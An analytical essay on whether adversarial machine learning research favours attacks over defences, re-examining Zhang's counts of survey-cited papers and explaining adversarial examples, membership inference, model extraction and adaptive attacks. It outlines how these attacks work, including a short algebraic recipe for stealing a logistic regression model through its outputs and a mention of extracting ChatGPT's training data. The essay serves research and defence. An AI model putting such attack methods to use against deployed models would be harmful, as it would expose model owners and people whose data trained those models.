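# The balance between attack and defence research in adversarial machine learning

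## Attacks, defences and three threats to machine learning

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can make machine learning systems fail or leak information, and of how to protect against them. A machine learning system, or model, learns its behaviour from examples called its training set, and an attacker can exploit what it learned as well as ordinary flaws in the surrounding software. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes both the study of attacks and the design of systems that withstand them in the field. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes to a spam email could get it past a simple filter while keeping the message readable.

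When, if ever, should a field that has spent years finding attacks on a threat shift its effort to defences? Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that adversarial machine learning rewards attacks too strongly, even where researchers mapped the threat long ago. Defences have lagged. Rando, Zhang (a different Zhang) and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, describe resistance to tiny changes in an image as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. That record could be a reason to put more people on defence, or it could mean that the problem is so hard that more people would make little difference.

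### Three threats

Zhang gives three examples of threats that researchers have already spent years exploring: adversarial examples, membership inference and model extraction.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gives a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term. They took pictures that AlexNet, a neural network for recognising objects, labelled correctly, and changed the pixels so little that a viewer could hardly tell. AlexNet then labelled every altered picture in their illustration "ostrich". To find such a picture, they looked for the smallest change r to an image x that would make the model f give a label l of their choosing:

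minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r still in the valid range.

They could solve this only approximately, but that was enough to produce an adversarial example for every image they tried on every network they studied. Random noise does far less damage. When the researchers added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could barely read them, a network still got 51% right, but it got none right when the digits had much smaller, deliberate alterations. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different data.

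*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, reports a similar result in computer security. The target was software that detects malicious PDF files, which criminals have reason to fool. The attack follows the gradient of the detector's score, making the small changes to the file that lower the score fastest, until the detector classifies the file as harmless.

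Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati et al., 2016) brought to machine learning the older problem of using statistics about a group to tell whether a particular person is in it. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients with a certain disease to work out the right dose of a medicine. Anyone who can show that a woman's record was in the training set learns that she has the disease.

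The attack works because models tend to behave differently on records they were trained on, often with more confidence. Shokri and colleagues trained "shadow models" to imitate the target, using similar data. They knew which records each shadow model had been trained on, so they could train another model to distinguish those records from others by the shadow models' outputs, then apply it to the target. In one test, the target was a model that Google's prediction service had trained on 10,000 Texas hospital stays to predict a patient's main procedure. Half of the records they tested were in the training set, so random guessing would be right half the time. For half of the 100 procedures, more than 70% of the records that the attack flagged as members of the training set were members, and for over 20 procedures the figure was above 85%. The researchers did not identify any actual patients.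 According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), the danger is greater in medicine than in many other uses because hospitals often have few patients to train on and models trained on small groups memorise more.

Model extraction means copying a model's parameters or behaviour through access to its outputs or hardware. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated it on commercial services that let customers query a model without seeing inside it. One of these services, BigML, let model owners charge other users for each prediction. The researchers trained a decision tree (a model that reaches its answer through a branching series of questions) in their own BigML account, then copied it with 1,150 queries in 631 seconds. The copy gave the same answer as the original on every input they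 tested. BigML's lowest rates ranged from 10 cents to $5 per thousand queries, depending on the subscription, so an attacker would have paid between about 12 cents and $6.

For some models the theft is school algebra. A logistic regression with d input features returns a probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)),

where x is the input and the d weights w and the constant β are the secret. Rearranging gives w·x + β = ln(p / (1 − p)), a linear equation in d + 1 unknowns. An attacker who sends d + 1 random inputs and reads off the probabilities can almost always solve for the whole model.

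### Threat models and adaptive attacks

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In the Texas test, the attacker wanted to know whether a record was in the training set, could see only the model's outputs, and could train imitation models on similar data. The BigML attacker had the same kind of access but wanted to make a working copy of the model with as few queries as possible. For adversarial examples in images, researchers often assume the attacker wants any wrong label, knows everything about the model, and can change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range.

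Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence. An attacker with no limits could rewrite the model's internal numbers, so a security claim that doesn't specify the attacker is either untestable or trivially false. They write the usual limit for images as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, meaning that the distance D between the original image x and the altered version x′ may not exceed a small number ε. They also recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers have long made the same assumption, known as Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may keep a key secret, because a leaked key is easy to replace, but should not rely on keeping the method secret.

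The limits also apply to anyone who claims to have broken the defence. If its designers say it resists changes of up to 1.5 on one measure of distance, a critic who succeeds with small changes on another measure has not broken it. Carlini and colleagues still call such a result important and useful, since it may show that the designers' claim has little practical value.

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. The definition in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attacker starts only once the defence is completely specified, and that only the threat model restricts the attacker. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack to test it.

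Goodfellow and Papernot describe a thought experiment in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* A defender stops reporting probabilities and returns only the most likely label. Attacks that follow the gradient now fail, because a slight change to the image no longer changes the output. An attacker who knows about this defence can train a substitute model, make adversarial examples for it, and send them to the defended model, which very often misclassifies them too. The defence hid the model's weak points without removing any, and only an attack designed with the defence in mind reveals this.

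### Four kinds of attack paper

An attack paper's main contribution is to find, demonstrate, improve or evaluate a way of exploiting a weakness, while a defence paper's is to prevent, detect, mitigate or rule out such exploitation. These definitions follow Zhang's rule for sorting papers, which takes some judgement to apply because many papers do both. For example, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) presented a fast way to make adversarial examples and then used them to train a more accurate model. Zhang labelled mixed papers by their dominant contribution and set aside those that had no clear one.

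There are very different kinds of attack paper, and the case for moving effort to defence depends heavily on which kind the field would give up.

Some attack papers reveal a new kind of weakness. Szegedy and colleagues, for example, showed that a change too small to see could make a neural network misclassify an image, which was unexpected for networks so good at recognising objects. But people can disagree about how new a weakness is. Biggio and Roli complain that work on neural networks kept rediscovering what people studying spam filters and malware detectors already knew.

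Other papers improve attacks on a known weakness, so that they take less computation, succeed more often or need less access. The earlier search for adversarial examples took a lot of computation, while the method of Goodfellow and colleagues needed a single step, which made it practical to train models on large numbers of adversarial examples as a defence. A better attack can also correct an estimate of risk. According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, work from 2022 showed that the standard shadow-model attack substantially understates how much models leak about their training data. A hospital that had been reassured by testing its model with the older attack would have had good reason to test again. A slightly higher success rate on a model that everyone already considers exposed is much less useful.

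A third group of papers applies a known attack to a new target. There are many examples in model extraction. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), a study of model stealing, cites separate papers on extracting language models built on BERT, models that translate one kind of image into another, and models trained by reinforcement learning (by trial and reward). Such a paper is more informative when the outcome was uncertain beforehand. If the new target has a feature that could plausibly have stopped the attack, it is useful to know that it didn't, but often there is no such feature. Work on new targets has been a large part of the field. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that attack research had flourished while defence moved slowly, and they described attack research as the study of adversarial examples "on new domains or under new threat models".

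Finally, some attack papers test a proposed defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen of the defences they examined, which had recently been published at leading machine learning conferences. The designers had tried to test these defences against adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) tested a defence that had looked promising, partly because it had stood up well to AutoAttack, a state-of-the-art attack. It found that the defence was obscuring the gradient, much as in Goodfellow and Papernot's thought experiment, and was weaker than its designers had claimed.

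Papers of this last kind most naturally count as attack papers under Zhang's rule, since their main contribution is to show that something can be exploited. Researchers also rely on them to find out which defences work, so they would need more of these papers if they proposed twice as many defences.

### Three meanings of balance

People who say that attack and defence research are out of balance may mean that one has more papers than the other, that the same work earns more reward in one than in the other, or that a different split of effort would give more protection.

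Equal numbers of attack and defence papers would be a poor goal, though easy to check, because one attack paper broke thirteen defences, and one sound defence could in principle prevent a threat that a hundred attack papers had explored. Zhang finds more attack papers than defence papers among the works that surveys of the field cite, but does not ask for equal numbers or for fewer attack papers.

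Equal reward, which is a question of fairness and incentives, means that a good defence paper has the same chance of publication and recognition as an attack paper that took as much skill and taught readers as much. Paper counts alone are not enough to establish this. Attack papers might be more numerous because reviewers favour them or because they take less time to write, and those explanations call for different remedies. Acceptance rates for submissions of comparable quality would be better evidence.

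With a fixed number of researchers, the split between attack and defence work that gives the most protection is the one at which another month of work would add as much protection on either side. That could mean five attack papers for every defence paper when a threat is new and its extent is unknown, and five defence papers for every attack paper ten years later. It could also mean little research of either kind, if the threat turns out to be minor or the remaining problems are ones for engineers.

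Zhang's argument draws on the last two meanings. The demand for better incentives concerns reward, while the claim that another attack on a well-mapped threat may be worth less than a stronger mitigation concerns the split of effort. The two problems can occur separately. Even if reviewers were fair, the field could still produce too many attacks because attacks are quicker to publish. Reviewers could also be unfair to defence papers on a threat for which no amount of encouragement would yet produce a working defence.

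## How many attack and defence papers there are

The argument that the research is imbalanced starts from a count of papers. Zhang labelled by hand the works cited in 16 SoK papers. An SoK ("systematization of knowledge") paper organises and assesses the existing research on a security topic, so specialists have already selected the works in its reference list. All 16 come from security conferences, including USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P).

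Each work was labelled from its title and the SoK's description of it, and from its abstract if those left doubt. Zhang excluded surveys, benchmarks and data sets, then compared titles to remove duplicates, so that a paper in several reference lists counted once. That left 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, an attack-to-defence ratio of 1.24. Zhang does not say how many people did the labelling or how often they agreed, which matters because many papers in this field contain both an attack and a defence.

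The balance varies widely between SoKs. One on black-box attacks, in which the attacker does not see inside the model, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another covers certified defences, which come with a proof that no attack within a stated threat model can succeed, and cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. A third reviews simple models trained with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change what a computation reveals. It cites 31 defence papers and no attack papers.

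Zhang noticed that the SoKs that lean furthest towards attack are each about a kind of attack, and that the ones that lean towards defence are mostly about a kind of protection. Zhang takes this to mean that defences become prominent only when someone writes specifically about them. The broadest of the 16 SoKs, a 2018 overview of security and privacy in machine learning, fits that reading, with 40 attack papers and 22 defence papers, but it is only one overview and is eight years old. The pattern also means that the overall ratio depends on which subjects people chose for their SoKs.

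### What a few SoKs do to the total

Zhang lists the counts for each SoK, so readers can see how much the total depends on any one of them. Only the first row of the table below is Zhang's own result. The other rows are new calculations from Zhang's list, and they count a paper once for each SoK that cites it.

| Papers counted | Attack | Defence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang's result, duplicates removed | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
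| All 16 SoKs, duplicates kept | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without the SoK on black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without the SoK on certified defences | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Without either of those two | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |
| Without the SoKs on black-box attacks and physical side channels | 545 | 542 | 1.01 |
| With the labels swapped in the SoK on anti-facial-recognition | 752 | 598 | 1.26 |

The ratio ranges from 1.10 to 1.92 depending on which single SoK is left out. Leaving out both the SoK on black-box attacks and the one on physical side channels (copying a model by measuring the hardware that runs it) shrinks attack papers' lead to three. This pair is hand-picked, and there is no good reason to drop it, but a lead that depends almost entirely on two of the 16 reference lists is weak evidence about the whole field.

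Even so, 12 of the 16 SoKs in Zhang's table cite more attack papers than defence papers (the paper's text gives 11), and the median ratio of attack to defence papers is 1.8. The lead therefore does not come only from a few extreme cases, but its overall size is very uncertain.

Removing duplicates took out 143 attack entries but only 45 defence entries, so the ratio fell from 1.40 to 1.24. SoKs on different subjects evidently cite many of the same attack papers. Some of the overlap must also come from two 2025 SoKs on nearly the same attack. This attack reconstructs private training data from the updates that participants send in federated learning, a way of training a shared model without pooling the data. The lower figure is a better measure of where researchers have put their effort, because it counts each paper only once.

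The last row of the table shows the effect of relabelling work on anti-facial-recognition tools, which let people avoid identification, for example by altering their photographs. Zhang counts this work as attack research because the tools try to defeat a recognition system. This is consistent with the definition and gives 48 attack papers and 13 defence papers on these tools. Someone who cares about the person in the photograph would call the same tools a defence. Swapping the labels lowers the ratio with duplicates from 1.40 to 1.26, which is about the same effect as removing every duplicate.

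### Averages of ratios

Zhang also counted attack and defence papers in a second group of surveys, on subjects from deepfakes to speech recognition, and reports that attack papers outnumber defence papers there by 2.15 to 1 on average. This is the mean of 15 ratios, one per survey. Adding up the papers in the same 15 surveys gives 627 attack papers and 374 defence papers, a ratio of 1.68. (This total and the others in the rest of this discussion of surveys are again new arithmetic from Zhang's table.)

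The two figures differ because averaging ratios favours whichever side is in the numerator. Suppose one survey cites 40 attack papers and 10 defence papers, and another cites 10 and 40. Together they cite 50 of each, but their ratios of attack to defence papers are 4 and 0.25, which average 2.125. The attack-heavy survey dominates the average because a ratio can rise above 1 without limit but can't fall below 0. If you average defence papers per attack paper instead, you also get 2.125, and defence seems to be ahead by about two to one.

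The same thing happens with the real surveys. Across the 15, the mean number of attack papers per defence paper is 2.15, but the mean number of defence papers per attack paper is 0.76, which corresponds to 1.31 attack papers per defence paper. The pooled ratio is 1.68 either way. For the 16 SoKs, an average of ratios would be 4.3, and half of that would come from the SoK on black-box attacks alone.

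Zhang's average also leaves out a survey. Zhang mentions 21 surveys in the text, but the table lists 24, of which 16 have both an attack count and a defence count. Zhang averaged only 15 of these. The other, which has no stated ratio, is a 2025 survey of machine unlearning (making a trained model forget particular data). With 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers, it leans further towards defence than any of the 15, and including it lowers the pooled ratio to 1.45. Zhang gives no reason for the omission and uses the survey's counts elsewhere, though unlearning is arguably not a defence against an attacker.

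### The three threats

The overall ratio combines largely unrelated subjects. The counts for adversarial examples, membership inference and model extraction (often called model stealing) are more relevant to the claim that some threats are ready for a shift to defence. The next table gives Zhang's figures for the surveys on these threats. A dash means Zhang reports no count.

| Threat | Subject of the survey | Year | Attack | Defence | Ratio |
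|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Object recognition | 2020 | 27 | 45 | 0.60 |
| | Physical attacks on surveillance | 2023 | 25 | 7 | 3.57 |
| | Physical attacks on smart cameras | 2023 | 94 | – | – |
| | Physical attacks on computer vision | 2024 | 86 | – | – |
| | Physical attacks and defences | 2026 | 56 | 31 | 1.81 |
| Membership inference | Machine learning in general | 2022 | 64 | 35 | 1.83 |
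| | Defences | 2023 | 17 | 54 | 0.31 |
| | Federated learning | 2024 | 24 | 15 | 1.60 |
| | Large-scale models | 2025 | 25 | – | – |
| Model stealing | Extraction attacks | 2023 | 18 | – | – |
| | Stealing and defences | 2023 | 76 | 36 | 2.11 |

Four of the five surveys on adversarial examples are about physical attacks, such as stickers or patterns that fool a camera. The fifth, from 2020, covers object recognition more generally and cites more defence papers than attack papers. The SoKs on black-box attacks and certified defences both deal mainly with adversarial examples. Together they cite 191 attack papers and 167 defence papers, a ratio of 1.14, but each cites very few papers from the other side.

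The three membership inference surveys that count both attack and defence papers have a combined 105 attack papers and 104 defence papers. The totals are close because one survey is specifically about defences. Without it, there are 1.76 attack papers for every defence paper. The SoK on membership inference against language models has 43 attack papers and 8 defence papers, although it criticises the methods of many of those attack papers.

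Of the three threats, model extraction is the one where attack papers outnumber defence papers most consistently across surveys. The one survey with both counts has 2.11 attack papers for every defence paper. Two SoKs, one on physical side channels (70 attack papers to 16 defence papers) and one on models that run on users' own devices (30 to 26), have a combined ratio of 2.38.

The dashes in the table are all in the defence column. The four surveys with dashes have attacks as their stated subject and cover 223 attack papers in total. If Zhang had found defence papers in them, the pooled ratios for these threats could be higher or lower.

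### Security, machine learning and vision conferences

Zhang also sorted the papers from the SoKs by venue. Security venues had published 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers, a ratio of 2.10, while AI venues had published 332 and 297, a ratio of 1.12. If these figures exclude duplicates, as the overall count does, the remaining 123 attack papers and 131 defence papers are preprints or appeared in other venues. Overall, there are 126 more attack papers than defence papers, and security venues account for 99 of that difference, although they published only a quarter of the papers. Outside security venues, the ratio is 1.06.

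All four leading security conferences publish more attack papers than defence papers, with attack-to-defence ratios from 1.95 at ACM CCS to 3.50 at USENIX Security and NDSS and IEEE S&P in between. Four big machine learning and AI conferences publish slightly more defence papers, with ratios of 0.95 at ICLR, 0.84 at ICML, 0.82 at NeurIPS and 0.71 at AAAI. The ratios are much higher at computer vision conferences, which Zhang includes among the AI venues, at 4.64 for CVPR, 10 for ICCV and 17 for ECCV. A ratio of exactly 17 probably means that there were very few defence papers, perhaps only one, so a few more could change the figures for ICCV and ECCV considerably.

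An earlier count supports the contrast between machine learning and vision. In *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), Akhtar, Mian and colleagues identified more than 400 papers on adversarial attacks and defences published over three years at six leading machine learning and vision conferences. About 74% of the papers at machine learning conferences dealt with defence, compared with 40% at vision conferences. If all the other papers were about attacks, there would be 0.35 attack papers per defence paper in machine learning and 1.5 in vision. Some were probably about neither, which would make both ratios lower.

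Both counts show vision conferences leaning more towards attack than machine learning conferences do, but they differ on how far. Akhtar and colleagues' figures give a ratio of at most 1.5 attack papers per defence paper at vision conferences, much lower than the 4.64 that Zhang found at CVPR. Akhtar and colleagues also write that machine learning conferences were publishing attack and defence papers almost as often as vision conferences. If the two groups of conferences had published equal numbers, about 57% of all the papers would have been about defence, whereas Zhang's sample leaned towards attack.

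Part of the disagreement may come from the two SoKs that strongly affect the total. Akhtar and colleagues report that black-box attacks were becoming popular at vision conferences, while certified defences and training on adversarial examples stood out at machine learning conferences. An SoK with 172 papers on black-box attacks will therefore add many attack papers from vision conferences. A count that starts from conference programmes avoids this problem, although this one covers only adversarial examples and is now five years old.

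A count of security conference programmes gives a very different result from Zhang's. In *Who Shares What?*, Walter, Sauerwein and Woods (2026) collected 9,728 abstracts from ten conferences held between 2014 and 2022. Four were the academic conferences that Zhang singles out as leading. The other six were industry events, including the hacker convention DEFCON and two conferences on cyber insurance. The researchers used gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, to label each abstract with one word: offensive, defensive or neutral. They checked 264 abstracts by hand, and the model's label matched theirs for 92.4%.

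Defensive talks outnumbered offensive ones everywhere except at DEFCON, where 64% of talks were offensive, 15% defensive and 20% neutral. At the insurance conferences, 1% were offensive, 44% defensive and 55% neutral. Some of the four academic conferences also accepted more neutral work than offensive work.

USENIX Security has more defence papers than attack papers in one count, but three and a half times as many attack papers as defence papers in the other. The most obvious difference is that Walter and colleagues looked at all of computer security, most of which has nothing to do with machine learning. Both counts could be right if AI security is unusual. In that case, Zhang's suggestion that security research in general favours attacks would be wrong, because the same conferences accept plenty of defence papers on other subjects. The explanation would have to be particular to AI. For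 example, people with a new way of training a robust model might prefer to send it to a machine learning conference.

It is also possible that the conferences publish a reasonable number of AI defence papers that SoKs seldom cite. Zhang acknowledges that the count reflects how surveys present the field, which may differ from what the field produces.

The way papers were labelled could also explain some of the gap. The language model was given no definition of "offensive" or "defensive". A paper that reveals a flaw in a web browser and then recommends a fix might well be labelled defensive, but under Zhang's rule it would be an attack paper if finding the flaw was the main contribution. The hand check doesn't rule this out, since the people doing it may have applied the words in the same way as the model. Someone could settle this by using Zhang's rule to label every AI security paper from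 these four conferences, whether or not an SoK cites it.

### The gap over time

In Zhang's sample, attack and defence papers were about equally rare until 2015. Attack papers have outnumbered defence papers since around 2016. The gap widened between 2017 and 2022 and was largest in 2021. After 2022, both numbers fell and the gap narrowed.

Zhang warns that the narrowing may only be citation lag. SoKs take a long time to research, write, review and publish, so they miss recent papers of both kinds. Five of the 16 SoKs appeared in 2023 or earlier, so they can hardly have cited anything from late 2023, and only five appeared as late as 2025. Suppose researchers wrote 120 relevant attack papers and 80 defence papers in some year, a gap of 40. If the SoKs had so far cited only a quarter of each, the sample would contain 30 attack papers and 20 defence papers, a gap of 10. The gap would seem to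 have shrunk by three quarters, even though the ratio of attack to defence papers had stayed at 1.5.

The same arithmetic weakens one of Zhang's own arguments. Zhang is responding to the view that a young field needs a lot of attack papers, because researchers have to find out how systems fail before they can protect them. He replies that the gap should then have narrowed as the field matured, but it persisted and widened. However, both numbers were growing, so the gap could widen without any change in the balance. A field that goes from 12 attack papers and 10 defence papers a year to 120 and 100 has a gap ten times as large but the same ratio. The ratio for each year would be a better test, at least up to about 2021, before citation lag becomes serious.

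Even yearly ratios for the whole field would not be a fair test, because new threats keep appearing. The early papers on membership inference against machine learning models and on stealing models through prediction services both date from 2016, just as the gap was opening, and attacks on language models came later. If research on every threat began with a burst of attack papers and then moved towards defence, a field that kept adding threats could lean towards attack for decades. Testing whether a particular threat has matured without such a shift would require following the ratio for that threat alone. Zhang has made the labelled data public, including each paper's year, so it should be possible to try this.

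### The size of the field

These samples are small compared with the whole literature. Nicholas Carlini, who has helped break many published defences, kept a list of papers on adversarial examples from arXiv, the site where most researchers in the field post their work. The list had more than 1,000 papers according to Carlini (2018), a reading guide he last updated in November 2019. It had 13,697 when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announced that the university would continue it. By 1 September 2026, Waseda had added 2,806 papers, or about 240 a month, including 226 from August. This brought the total to roughly 16,500.

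The continuation is less exact than Carlini's original list. A program trained on that list estimates how likely each new arXiv paper is to belong on it, and the page shows every paper that scores at least 40%. The program is good at distinguishing papers that belong from those that don't, but some of the papers shown have little to do with fooling a model, such as one from August 2026 on recognising AI-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. The count of 2,806 is therefore probably somewhat too high for adversarial examples alone, though the rough scale is clear.

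Zhang's 1,162 papers would make up less than a tenth of Carlini's original list even if all of them were on it. Many are not, because Zhang also counts research on privacy and model extraction. The papers that specialists choose to cite are probably better known and more influential than the rest. Zhang's method cannot detect whether the balance of attack and defence is different among the thousands of papers that no SoK mentions.

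Neither list labels papers as attacks or defences, and the titles suggest that labelling them would be hard. Ten papers from August 2026 score 99% or more on Waseda University's page. Going by their titles, four propose defences and two propose attacks. The other four either do both, like one on "evading and hardening malware detectors", or measure how robust a type of model is. Ten papers are far too few to estimate a ratio, but they show that hard-to-label papers may be as common as easy ones. If so, the rule for classifying them could affect whether the count shows more attacks or more defences.

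### What a count can show about neglect

Even a reliable count would not show that more work on defence would give more protection.

Some papers counted as attacks test proposed defences. Zhang's sample has 644 attack papers, 126 more than the number of defence papers. If about a fifth of the attack papers tested defences, the rest would not outnumber the defence papers. Nobody has published that breakdown for these papers, and it would be more useful than the ratio of attack to defence papers.

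Papers also take different amounts of work. If the average defence paper took a quarter more effort than the average attack paper, 518 defence papers would take about as much effort as 644 attack papers. That seems quite possible, given how much a defence has to withstand before anyone believes it works. Some defences also never become papers. An SoK on stealing models from users' devices says that for several kinds of theft its authors were "not aware of industry defense solutions", but Zhang points out that companies may have such defences and keep them private.

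A better count could draw on DBLP, a large computer science bibliography, and classify papers by topic at scale, as Zhang suggests. A random sample from Carlini's list and its continuation would also avoid depending on what SoK authors chose to write about, at least for adversarial examples. Two people could independently label each paper and record whether an attack paper revealed a new weakness, improved a known attack, applied it to a new target or tested a defence. This would show how much attack work is of the kind that people could most easily give up, though it wouldn't measure the value of another defence paper.

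The existing counts are most useful for particular threats. Eight defence papers on membership inference against language models is a small number by any measure, and a good reason to ask whether researchers have missed something there. For adversarial examples, a single SoK cites 162 defence papers, so a lack of attempts is not what has held back protection against them.

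## Why a defence is harder to establish than an attack

An attack paper has to show that at least one attack allowed by the threat model succeeds, while a defence paper has to show that every such attack fails. Zhang describes this in terms of logic, calling attack claims existential and defence claims implicitly universal.

A single altered image that the model mislabels proves that an attack can work, and anyone with the model can check it. Failed attacks don't prove that a defence works, because an untried alteration might still succeed. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and limiting the change in each to 8/255 leaves up to 17 possible values per number. One picture can therefore have up to 17^3072 altered versions, a number with about 3,780 digits, which is too many to test. Goodfellow and Papernot add that researchers lack good theoretical tools for describing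 which alterations will succeed, which makes it very hard to argue in general that a defence rules them out.

The chance that a defence remains unbroken falls with each additional attempt to break it. If a defence has an 80% chance of withstanding each of ten independent attempts, its chance of withstanding all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. To have an even chance of withstanding them all, it would need about a 93% chance against each.

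Attacks are seldom independent tests of a defence, so withstanding ten of them can mean less than it seems to. Ten attacks that all follow the gradient will tend to fail together against a defence that hides it. Similarly, Goodfellow and Papernot note that models trained on adversarial examples made in one quick step usually resist new examples of the same kind, but slower attacks that take many steps usually fool them.

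A proof can take the place of testing. Differential privacy limits what a model reveals, regardless of what the attacker knows, and in cryptography, given reasonable assumptions, a defender can reliably send a message that an attacker can't read. A claim about every possible attack can therefore sometimes be proved, but for many threats to machine learning nobody has a proof that covers the attacks people care about.

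### Zhang's six explanations

Zhang gives six reasons why the literature has more attacks than defences. They concern novelty, evaluation, publication, the arms race between the two sides, cost, and secrecy in industry.

On novelty, Zhang argues that one new failure is often enough for a paper, and that every new model or interface gives attackers something else to break. The evidence is an SoK on membership inference against language models, which describes a surge of research on such attacks after the GPT models came out, much of it poorly evaluated. This shows that a new target attracted attacks, but not that reviewers would have rejected equally novel defences.

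One reviewer's experience suggests otherwise. *Reviewing at S&P 2026* describes 20 papers that its author reviewed for IEEE S&P, which accepted only two of them. Many of the 20 revealed unknown vulnerabilities, but the conference rejected them because they read more like technical write-ups than scientific papers. This is a tiny sample, and other venues may have accepted the rejected papers, but revealing a new vulnerability was not enough to get a paper into this conference.

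The explanation based on evaluation is closest to the logical difference. According to Zhang, an attack can succeed by breaking one version of one model in favourable conditions, whereas people expect a defence to work across many models, data sets and attackers without making the model much slower or less accurate. Zhang's best example is gradient inversion, the reconstruction of training data from federated learning updates. These attacks are often strongest in the easy case where each update comes from a single record. The example shows that researchers test attacks in easy conditions, but it does not show how reviewers treat defences.

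Zhang also cites *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) as evidence of lax standards for attacks. The paper finds that many researchers test only on easy targets, where almost every attack succeeds. But its experiments also show that researchers often underestimate an attack by stopping it too early. One attack's success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for longer. More careful testing would have made that threat look worse, which fits poorly with Zhang's view that loose evaluation exaggerates threats.

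Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues write in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) that the many broken defences of the past have led reviewers to suspect weak testing even when nothing in a paper suggests it. Defence designers rarely have time to run more tests during the short review period, so this suspicion often leads to rejection. The paper gives no acceptance rates to support this.

A published attack can rest on generous assumptions about what the attacker knows. In a 2023 USENIX paper, a hospital employee opens a patient's record and makes other requests to keep a detector from noticing. The employee knows how the detector works inside and knows some or all of the hospital's access log, which averages 82,498 requests a week. Even 30% of a week's log is 24,749 requests. Eykholt and colleagues calculate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe only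 140. That figure is probably too low, because one patient can generate several requests and the attacker can also watch colleagues, but the doctor would have to observe more than 170 times as many requests to know 30% of the log.

Zhang is more tentative about publication. A surprising vulnerability makes a clear story, while a claim to have withstood every attack tried is hard to verify and easy to overturn later. Zhang cites, as indirect support, an SoK showing that a defence against one threat can weaken protection against another, which gives reviewers more to check. This might lead reviewers to prefer attack papers, but showing that they do would require acceptance rates for comparable submissions. *Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system*, a study of peer review in computer security, draws on interviews with 21 programme committee members, which can reveal how reviewers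 think but can't provide those rates.

The arms race could increase the number of attack papers or the number of defence papers. Zhang suggests that attackers gain more prestige because people see attacks as lasting discoveries and defences as temporary. Zhang's example is certified defences, which often work for small models but not for large ones, so researchers have to keep producing new ones. This is evidence of technical difficulty rather than of prestige, and it gives researchers a reason to write another defence paper whenever a defence fails or doesn't scale. The example also comes from the SoK that cites the most defence papers in Zhang's sample.

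Cost is the explanation with the most plausible mechanism. Copying a neural network through physical side channels takes only fairly accessible laboratory equipment, whereas stopping it may require redesigned chips. If cost were a major cause, attack papers should outnumber defence papers by more where a defence needs new hardware. There is some sign of this in the SoK on physical side channels, which has 4.4 attack papers for every defence paper, compared with 2.9 and 1.8 in the two SoKs on gradient inversion, where simple software changes can help. But the ratio is 34.4 in the SoK on black-box attacks, and defending against those does not usually require new hardware.

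Published defences may also be scarce because companies keep working ones private. If so, Zhang's case that defence is neglected is weaker, though outsiders still can't test or learn from unpublished defences.

Machine learning conferences provide a test of all six explanations, because NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI publish slightly more defence papers than attack papers. Wherever a defence is published, it has to face every permitted attack, and redesigning a chip costs the same. Evaluation, the arms race, cost and secrecy therefore can't by themselves explain why USENIX Security publishes more attack papers than defence papers when NeurIPS doesn't, though they may reduce the number of defence papers at both. The difference must have more to do with what people submit or what reviewers accept. Machine learning conferences may have lower standards for defences. The thirteen defences that Tramèr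 and colleagues broke came from such conferences, so defences that should not have passed review may account for some of the balance there.

### The case for a strict standard

An exaggerated attack mostly wastes money and attention, but a false defence can do more harm than no defence, because people who trust it take risks they would otherwise avoid. For example, a hospital that believes its training method hides patients' records may release a model it would have kept private.

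Reviewers can also reasonably suspect a defence without finding anything wrong with it. Suppose one in five submitted defences works, and a broken defence still passes its designers' own tests half the time. Of 100 submissions, 20 working defences and 40 broken ones will pass. A reviewer who knows only that a defence passed should then give it a two-in-three chance of being broken. Two more independent tests, each as demanding as the first, would reverse the odds, leaving 20 working defences and 10 broken ones.

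Carlini (2024), in *Why I attack*, adds that weaknesses range from those that developers can fix to those that nobody can. If a fix is possible, he favours giving the developers time before publishing. As a student at Berkeley, he found that he could change other students' enrolment if they visited a web page he controlled, and he kept quiet for four years. The people who had built the system were gone, and students had to use it. When he and his colleagues found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, they gave OpenAI 90 days before publishing.

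He argues that if no fix is possible, waiting only adds victims. Broken encryption is the clearest case. A better cipher protects new messages, but anyone who has already downloaded files encrypted with the old one can now read them.

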